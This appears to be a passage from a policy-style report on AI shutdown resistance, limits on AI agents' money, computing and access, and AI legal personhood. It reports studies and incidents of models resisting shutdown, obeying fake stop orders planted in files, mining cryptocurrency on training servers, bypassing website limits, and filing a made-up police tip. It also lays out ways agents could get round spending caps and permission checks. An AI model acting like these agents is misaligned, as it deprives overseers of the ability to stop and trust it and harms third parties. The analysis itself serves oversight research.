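Thorstad thinks POST training makes agents much less useful. He imagines a maze that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The longer run leaves time to collect a second coin. A conventional agent presses the button, but a neutral one would press it only half the time, even if the longer run offered a thousand more coins.

He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail for tax evasion, you will be better off having kept the money, so you should not pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

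Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no preference between running for a long time and a short time, so it is not making a mistake by its own standards. This argument defends the agent's rationality but doesn't show that the agent would be useful to an owner who cares how long it runs.

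Thornley's own example shows a risk of making an agent neutral about when it is shut down. The agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it works legally, it has a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1%. Working legally brings in $100 on average and stealing brings in $3, but the neutral agent steals because it gets an extra dollar whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that the owner can shut the agent down, train it to care about the law and try again. That is reasonable for mistakes people notice and can undo, but less so if the first theft is large.

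In other respects the tax is smaller than Thorstad's maze suggests. Only a shutdown signal counts as the end of a run, so a neutral robot still waits for traffic before crossing the road. Outside mazes, agents choose between different probabilities of early and late shutdown, so they would not have to pick at random. Whether the remaining tax is acceptable depends partly on how often agents resist shutdown without this training.

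### Do today's models stop when asked?

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Some found ways to keep answering questions. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

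These models had instructions to finish the task and none to accept shutdown. When a user's message told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind then explained to three models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

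This suggests that most of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions, which is reassuring about the models' motives. Their behaviour is less reassuring, because people who need to stop an agent in a hurry may not word the order carefully.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They took records of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off partway, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model to continue. The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. Seven models each faced 50 tasks from each source, with six kinds of order at ten points per task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its trusted operator.

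The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which models could not check who was asking. In another set, they hid a fake order to stop in a file or database that the model was reading, and the right response was to carry on.

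| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Ignored a real order, signature check available | Ignored a real order, no check available | Obeyed a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
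| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check, models that usually obeyed real orders tended to fall for fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anybody, while Fable 5 ignored nearly every fake order but also almost a quarter of the real ones. With a check available, Fable 5 always stopped. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion, since an agent that anyone can stop is easy to sabotage. Developers can reduce this suspicion by giving operators a way to prove who they are. (Who should have the authority to give the order is a separate question.)

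On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models put the task first or said they had nearly finished, and others misread the order. When a message told Kimi K3 to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the command to postpone. On the benchmarks, most of the models that failed to comply issued the next command without announcing a refusal, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

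Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, found it very easy to identify the benchmark transcripts as evaluations. Doing the same for the SWE-chat transcripts was about as hard as for records of real use, so the 1.4% rate there is the most informative of the three. But the models were pursuing goals users had given them, and an agent with a hidden goal of its own might resist more. The tests also begin only when the order arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge.

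### What developers ask of their models

Developers also put their expectations in writing and train models to follow them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. It gives this priority over the models' other values during the current stage of AI development. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to help with work it considers wrong, but it may not resist correction through lies, sabotage or escape. Anthropic also asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways and to be willing to turn down power it should not have.

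OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, is built on faithfulness to what people intend. It lets models use judgement within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. A 2025 version was more specific about resources, telling models not to adopt self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, or gathering computing power, data or credentials as goals of their own.

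These rules cover more than the shutdown tests because they also forbid deception and seeking unauthorised power. But they apply only to power that a model seeks without permission. If a company gives a model its bank account and passwords for a legitimate job, the model can follow the rules and still control a great deal.

### A button nobody wants to press

A perfectly obedient agent keeps running until someone tells it to stop. In the off-switch game, switching the AI off is worth 0 to the person, so a person who makes no mistakes blocks every harmful action. But suppose an AI runs a company's accounts and nobody on the staff can do the work any more, so switching it off would cost the company 12. If the AI proposes an action that will cost 10, a manager who judges correctly will let it go ahead. The off switch then doesn't prevent the harm, even though the AI has deferred and the manager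 has made no mistake.

Pressure to delegate work to an AI makes shutting it down more disruptive, because each task a company hands over makes the AI harder to do without. Corrigibility could speed up this delegation, because an agent that reliably stops when told to is safer to hand work to. If Klarna had been unable to find people to take back its customer-service work, it would have made little difference that its AI accepted shutdown.

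Corrigibility is still valuable in such a company. If the owners rebuild their ability to work without the system, a corrigible AI will let them take the work back, while one that resists shutdown may not. But that ability requires paying for spare staff, who seem like a waste of money while the AI is working well.

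## Limits on money, computing power and access

A company can limit what its AI agent is able to use even if it does not know whether the agent has the right goals or would stop when told to. An agent that cannot get into the payroll system cannot change anyone's wages, whatever its goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a system's access to the outside world as a source of danger separate from its capability and autonomy. A company can also change an agent's access without retraining the model.

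### Where each limit applies

A hospital that uses an AI agent to restock its storeroom can give the agent only the permissions the job needs. The agent can then read stock levels and order from approved suppliers, but it cannot open patient records. Security engineers call this least privilege, and they also apply it to employees and ordinary programs. The hospital's computer system enforces these limits whenever the agent tries to open a file or use a tool. The enforcement has to happen outside the model, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction in its prompt.

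A bank or card company can enforce a spending cap by declining any payment that exceeds it. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, the program that holds the money can do the same. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI and cryptocurrency interact, describes spending caps and limits on transaction rates as a natural fit for blockchains, where nobody can reverse a completed payment. It also proposes circuit breakers, which suspend an AI agent's permissions when it suddenly starts spending much faster, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing sharply. Even simple caps need some care, because a limit of $1,000 a day stops a single order for $50,000 but still lets the agent spend $365,000 in a year.

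Cloud providers, which rent out computers, can set a quota for each account and refuse to start more machines once the account reaches it. A quota matters even for an agent with no budget, because one resource can often be turned into another. An agent with the use of 100 processors that rent for $2 an hour each controls $4,800 worth of computing a day. Governments could also cap the computing power of whole companies, or agree on such caps internationally.

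Cloud and payment companies can also check who is opening an account before an AI agent has any resources. The check ties the account to a person or company that a court can reach. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers, such as renting servers, but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Newer models may do better, especially against weak checks such as requiring only a working phone number, which mostly tests whether a customer can pay for one. In a cybersecurity test that gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access by mistake, the model tried to get money to pay for a phone number, according to the technology site Android Authority.

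An agent must not be able to loosen its own limits, for example by making itself an administrator. A sensible rule is that an agent cannot give itself, or any agent it starts, broader permissions than it already has. The software that keeps the list of permissions can enforce this by checking each requested change, as long as the agent cannot edit the list directly.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | When it applies | What it misses |
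|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions restricted to the task | The company using the agent | When the agent tries to use a file or tool | Misuse of tools that the task needs |
| Spending cap | A bank, a card company or the program holding the money | Before a payment leaves | Money that other people spend for the agent |
| Cap on computing power | A cloud provider or the owner of the servers | When the agent asks for more machines | Misuse of machines it already has |
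| Identity check | Cloud and payment companies | When someone opens an account | People who open accounts on an agent's behalf |
| Ban on enlarging permissions | The software that keeps the list of permissions | When something requests a change | Agents that combine their permissions |

The last gap is that agents can combine their permissions. If one of the hospital's agents can read patient records and another can send email, neither can leak the records alone, but the first can ask the second to send them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, exceed their permissions, or continue after an explicit refusal. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a bad score can overstate the risk.

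### Ten thousand copies

A cap on how much money each agent can hold does little to limit the total if agents can start more agents. With a cap of $1,000 each, 10,000 copies can hold $10 million between them, and the total has no upper limit unless something also limits the number of copies. If all the copies instead share one $1,000 cap, starting another copy doesn't raise the total they can hold.

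Deciding which copies of a model should share a spending cap is harder. It makes more sense to cap each operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agents, than to put all copies of a model under one cap. A hospital with 50 agents would then have one budget for all of them. A popular model works for a huge number of unrelated customers, and if a million of them shared a cap of $10 million, each would have an average of $10, which is not enough to book a flight. Capping operators depends on identity checks, since an operator who can open accounts under 100 names can get 100 caps.

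An operator cap also misses copies of a model that work for different operators but share an unintended goal. If 10,000 hospitals each let an agent handle $1,000, no single hospital would see anything unusual when the agents began sending small sums to the same place. The model's developer or a payment company that handles many of the accounts might notice.

Cryptocurrency networks have a similar problem, called a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. As Allen and colleagues explain, Bitcoin and Ethereum deal with it by giving participants influence in proportion to their computing power or coins, so extra identities bring no extra influence. But this gives the most influence to whoever has the most resources, which is what a cap should prevent. Requiring a deposit for every new account has the same weakness. At $50 each, deposits for 10,000 accounts would total $500,000,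 which would stop a poor agent but not a rich one.

Copies of an AI system can share work as well as money. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI's models passed notes between separate training runs and used them to improve their answers. OpenAI warned that this can increase the computing power effectively available to an agent. If 100 runs each have a limit of one hour but can read each other's notes, a single run might benefit from up to 100 hours of work. A cap on computing power should therefore apply to the combined total of all runs that can communicate with each other.

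### Mining on the training servers

Agents have already used resources in ways their developers never intended. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Weixun Wang and colleagues, describes the training of ROME, a model for programming and other tasks with many steps. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

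The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its instructions did not mention these actions, and its tasks did not require them.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training on rewards. The phrase suggests instrumental convergence, but there is little evidence for that. The account of the incident quotes no reasoning in which the agent planned to use the money and does not report how often the mining happened. The agent may instead have learned a behavior that its training failed to discourage.

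A quota on computing power would not have prevented the mining in this incident, because the agent used processors that the team had already given it. The sandbox, a closed environment for running the agent's code, did not contain it either. The first warning came from a firewall that the cloud provider managed, not from the team's own training measurements. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer enforce some of the limits.

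### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, including government ones. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of these actions to persistence, meaning that a model that could not finish a task as given worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation, and another twice accessed public data that normally costs money.

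These models apparently exceeded their access just to finish their tasks, so an agent can do this without seeking power. Limits that work regardless of an agent's motives have the advantage of covering such cases.

Two cases involving Claude Haiku 4.5 show why written instructions are a poor substitute for technical limits. In one, the model was told to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the other, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took ten weeks to discover it. A technical block on submitting forms would have prevented both mistakes.

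Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company is fixing or removing training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Anthropic also tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped every one. Stopping known cases is a minimum requirement, and the tools may do worse on new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar tool that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The tool blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

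### Agents that pay their own bills

Most of these limits assume that a person or company controls the agent's accounts. In February 2026, a developer using the name Sigil presented Automaton, an AI agent intended to earn its own money, improve itself and copy itself. It would buy computing power from a marketplace called Conway Cloud. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, Conway Cloud takes payment in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency) and requires no account or identity check. Bankless adds that nobody has yet verified whether the marketplace works at meaningful scale.

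The news site ForkLog reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" with agents that pay their own bills. He thinks these agents produce junk today instead of solving useful problems, and will increase the risk of an irreversible disaster for humanity once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. He would rather have Ethereum provide guardrails for AI. His point about feedback applies even to harmless agents. An owner who pays an agent's bills has to decide every month whether it is worth keeping, but nobody has to make that decision when the agent pays them itself.

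In their survey, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone could release one on purpose, or an ordinary agent could escape from its sandbox and copy itself. They leave open how anyone could find and stop such an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

For now, an AI agent that relies on the most common stablecoins could lose access to its money. Circle and Tether, which issue two of these stablecoins, freeze tokens to enforce sanctions, and they could freeze an agent's tokens if they knew which ones it held. The agent could switch to a currency that no company can freeze, but the value of such currencies often swings widely, which makes it harder to plan for future bills.

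Regulation has a larger gap. As Allen and colleagues explain, financial rules apply mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency might never reach that point. If no person directs its payments, it is also unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible. (Whether the law should let an agent own the money is a separate question.)

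### A boutique and a café

An agent can pay its own bills only if it makes money, and so far agents have struggled to run businesses. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open and run a shop in San Francisco. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and was down $62,000 after four months. At that rate, $100,000 would last about six and a half months, after which an agent that had to rent its own servers would lose them.

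Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget within about a month and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went toward setting up the café, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs thinks it kept forgetting its earlier orders. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another AI agent, which ran a vending machine, to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

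These failures are only mildly reassuring. Four months' rent on Luna's shop came to $30,000, a cost that an agent selling software online would not have. Andon Labs did not expect the shop to make much money, and developers have since released stronger models.

Self-funding agents could also become numerous even if most of them fail. Suppose people launch 10,000 and 99% go broke. If the remaining 100 can copy themselves, and their number doubles every six months, there will be 10,000 again in a little over three years, all descended from agents that made a profit. Limiting copying and checking operators' identities at the start would be safer than counting on the agents to go broke.

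### Borrowed hands

An agent may not need much access of its own if it can get people and other software to act for it. Luna did this openly. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna chose the shop's employees, but Andon Labs formally employs and pays them. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That commits the company to $270,000, more than the $100,000 it gave Luna to spend.

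To keep an agent within its spending limit, a company could charge the agent's budget for anything people buy on its instructions, and count the full cost of a lease on the day someone signs it. When one program asks another to do something, the second could check what the first has permission to do. A hospital's email agent would then refuse to send patient records for an agent that lacks permission to send them itself.

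An agent with no budget can still steer people's spending through its advice. People can refuse that advice, and one of Luna's employees told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss". But refusal protects a company only while its staff know enough to disagree. Limits on access therefore restrict what an agent can do directly much better than they restrict its influence.

Narrow access also makes an AI system less useful. An assistant that can read a calendar, search the web and pay for tickets can arrange a whole trip, while one that lacks any of these abilities has to stop and ask for help. Anthropic could cut off internet access in its own tests, although this meant dropping some of them or moving them offline, and OpenAI cut it off in training after its own incidents. It would be much harder to cut off access for customers who use agents to work on the web.

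Spending caps have two advantages that the approval button at the investment fund lacked. They take less work than many other safeguards because, as Allen and colleagues point out, a user can set a policy once instead of approving every payment, which helps when an agent makes thousands of tiny ones. They also keep working when the agent is faster or cleverer than its owners, because the bank can enforce a cap without understanding why the agent wants to make a payment.

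A company that caps its AI agent's spending usually profits from raising the cap. If the agent does well with $1,000 a day but misses good deals because of the limit, the company has good reason to allow $10,000. Two more tenfold increases bring the limit to $1 million a day, without the agent ever breaking a rule or asking for more. A cap can therefore restrain an agent that seeks power, but it won't restrain an owner who wants to delegate more unless someone else controls the cap. A bank could control it, but a bank that earns a fee on every payment would also gain from a higher limit.

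## Whether AI systems may own property

AI systems cannot own property because they are not legal persons, meaning entities that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies are legal persons, so a bakery can own its ovens and borrow money in its own name. An AI system is property, like other software, and anything an AI agent buys with a hospital's money belongs to the hospital.

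Some lawmakers and researchers want AI systems to remain unable to own property, since a system that can own nothing cannot build up wealth of its own. Others would give AI systems a few legal rights, so that the systems have something to lose in a conflict with people and so that courts can hold them to their promises.

### Laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

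| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects from the legal definition of a "person" |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, bodies of water and various other things |

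None of these laws stops an AI from running a company that a person owns. A stricter Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts, and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also calls for a ban in its Pro-Human AI Declaration.

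The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel defend this position in *The Rights Monster*, which Hoel (2026) summarises in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*. The law recognises two kinds of person. Human beings are natural persons, a status that Hoel and Aguirre connect with human consciousness. They argue that even if today's AI systems are conscious in some way, their consciousness is not the kind that could justify this status.

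Companies are juristic persons, and Hoel and Aguirre think giving AI that status would start a slippery slope. People see human qualities in an AI far more easily than in a company, and an AI can argue for more rights itself. Some rights are also much more dangerous to grant to AI systems because they can be copied. If they could vote, for example, their copies would soon outnumber human voters. Hoel singles out the recommendation to use "qualiaphobic" AI, which apparently means AI that avoids having conscious experiences. Denying such systems personhood would then not wrong them.

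The history of companies gives some support to the worry that granting AI systems property rights would lead to further rights. US companies have gained many person-like rights over the centuries and can now spend money to influence elections. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) points out that law develops by analogy, so someone could argue from existing precedents to a form of AI personhood. But a society can also grant some rights and withhold others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart to solve particular problems. Foreign residents of the United States, for instance, can enforce contracts but cannot vote in federal elections.

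Another reason to deny AI systems legal personhood is that somebody has to answer for what they do. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how companies already use legal rights to resist liability. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, asked a Florida court to dismiss a wrongful-death suit, arguing that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words and that product-liability law did not cover its service. The judge accepted neither argument. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update, and an apology appeared under Grok's own name. If Grok were a legal person, xAI might be able to tell anyone Grok harmed to sue the chatbot instead of the company.

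### Why each side might attack first

The most detailed argument for granting AI systems rights is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They consider an AI that is roughly as capable as people and has goals its owner does not share. The owner can lawfully delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does.

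One model of this is a game between two players, humans and AIs. Either player can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

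Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how they rank.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose this right gives an obedient AI 1,500 and the people who exploit it 3,500, so that obeying is better for the AI than a war worth 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to share, since the AI needs at least 1,000 to obey and people need at least 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The AI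 might also doubt that people would respect a right that costs them money.

The game assumes an AI that resists correction. An AI trained to accept shutdown would have no reason to attack, so rights matter most if that training fails. But rights could also make shutdown harder. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to sue anyone who deliberately destroys them, which might make an owner hesitate to shut one down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* tries to reconcile rights with shutdown by balancing an AI's rights against safety and giving it due process. That seems workable for a planned retirement, but there may not be time for a hearing in an emergency.

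### How 1,667 trades could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three kinds of rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine for a company in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, each side does best by taking what the other provides and giving nothing in return. If the contract is enforceable, a court can order whoever breaks it to pay damages, so both sides keep their promises and both benefit.

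A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But the two sides can repeat a small trade as often as they like. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. So if trade can continue indefinitely, both sides do better by keeping the peace.

This calculation values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. If each trade is instead worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, because the AI is impatient or thinks that trade might end, all the trades together are worth 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% a year with one trade a week. An AI that traded weekly and saw a 4% chance each year of losing its trading partners would therefore do better by attacking.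 Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required, but above these limits no number is enough. Larger or more frequent trades would raise the yearly limits.

Even patient players might fight, because if one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while AI systems are weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. They do not think these rights would be hard to revoke, because they expect people to unite against AI rights after a frightening incident. But an AI that grows rich through honest trade may never cause such an incident.

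Research on human conflicts offers some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less interfaith conflict today in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, the two sides had something to offer each other, and neither was vastly more capable than the other.

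Salib and Goldstein also cite Portugal's inquisitors, who targeted rich Jewish merchants to take their wealth, even though this damaged the country's trade. They use the case to show why AI systems would need legal protection from people, but it could apply equally to people who trade with a much stronger AI.

### When people have little left to sell

Trade can keep the peace between people and AI systems only while people have something the AI systems want. An AI that does every job better than any person might still hire people, because of comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more.

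This argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need. An AI that needs more energy, for example, would have a reason to seize the power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a good wage. If an AI can do an hour of server maintenance with $2 of computing power, it has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Salib and Goldstein hope that computing power will be so valuable that such jobs pay very well. If it becomes cheap, people might still find work but be unable to live on the pay. Kulveit and colleagues warned of a similar outcome, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

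The cost of fighting gives an AI another reason to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Fighting would give each side 40% on average, so both prefer a peaceful split in which each gets more than that. If the AI instead had a 90% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5% of resources, fighting would be worth 85.5% of all resources to the AI and 9.5% to people. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but the AI would accept one only if it got more than 85.5%.

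Property and contract rights could prevent a violent takeover while letting AI systems acquire most of the world's resources. Salib and Goldstein recognise that contracts would let an AI accumulate computing power one unit at a time. They would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They also suggest forbidding AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence, with fines based on how much a violation helped the AI gain power. They concede that an AI would gain nothing from trading with people, whatever its rights, if it could defeat them with almost no effort or loss and had no use for their work.

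### Companies that people own and AI systems run

A court cannot fine an AI unless it knows which AI caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and works with models from several other companies. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the others accepts responsibility.

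To deal with this, the law would have to trace each action to a responsible person and identify which AI systems share a goal. Arbel and colleagues compare the second task to dealing with twins, one of whom always takes the blame for both. Punishing that twin won't improve the other's behavior if the other doesn't care about her sister.

One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Every official action would require a digital certificate, which would let a court trace the action to the company and its owners. The AI in charge could give other AI systems narrower permissions than its own.

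Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to respond to fines. Their argument, which they call the resource constraint thesis, builds on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI needs computing power and money whatever its goals. The systems in charge of an A-corp would therefore share control only with systems that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's money. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money and disappear. A fine on a surviving A-corp would hurt the goals of the systems that ran it, so they would have a reason to obey the law.

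The need that makes an agent sensitive to fines also gives it a reason to gather resources. Competition would favour the A-corps that were best at getting and keeping money, whether or not their owners wanted them to expand. An agent with modest goals would be safer in this respect but harder to deter. For example, an agent with the risk-averse utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, with *α* at 0.01, would lose less than 0.005% of its maximum possible utility from money if it had $10,000 and a court fined it $9,000.

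Human ownership of A-corps gives people some protection against gradual disempowerment, because the profits belong to the human owners. But if no person knows how to run the business, its owners could have a good income and little influence over how the business makes it. People who own no shares would not receive that income.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, may be the first state to try a similar idea. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in July 2026. Her co-author was John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, a company that turns laws and regulations into software. An AI agent would run the AIC day to day, and the AIC could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

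The public broadcaster WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* gives the main terms for AICs. Each AIC would have a single member, a person or an organisation, who must make sure it has adequate capital. The member would be liable for its debts only if they neglected this duty or used the company to break the law or commit fraud. The AI agent would have to log its activities. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

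AICs would begin in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with its own rules and a time limit. The draft bill creates a committee and an administrator for the sandbox, and gives organisations 30 months to apply. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI sandbox subcommittee, told WHYY that the regulatory sandbox should not be confused with the sealed computing environments, also called sandboxes, from which AI agents have escaped. He said that such escapes are no reason to abandon the regulatory sandbox, just as a fire getting through a wall is no reason to scrap the fire code.

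But a fire code protects people by setting specific requirements, and Delaware has given few details. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state has no overarching plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause, and that it was unclear whom the sandbox would admit. David Hoffman, another law professor, warned of "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez says the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

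There is also a possible conflict of interest. Stan points out that the official who would run the scheme wrote the proposal with the founder of Norm Ai, the firm building it. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the firm.

Delaware's lawmakers are due to consider the draft when they return in January 2027. Governor Matt Meyer supports going ahead with light regulation, but State Senator Stephanie Hansen says recent incidents of AI agents going rogue give her "a lot of pause".

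The proposal gives rights to the company, not to the AI. Hoel thinks this difference offers little protection, because an AI that runs a company can use all of the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. But the AI can use those rights only while it runs the company. If the owner dismisses it, it loses access to them, whereas it would keep them if it held them itself.

| Arrangement | Who owns the assets | Who pays for harm |
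|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool, as today | The person or company using it | The user or the developer, depending on the case |
| Delaware's AIC | The AIC, which has one member | The AIC, and the member only after neglecting its capital or using it unlawfully |
| A-corp | The A-corp, which people own | The A-corp, and any owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm |
| Rights that Salib and Goldstein propose | The AI | The AI |

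### One business split into a thousand

The capital of a company created for an AI (an AIC) can compensate only that company's victims. This matters because creating another AIC costs almost nothing, as Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues in a paper abstracted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

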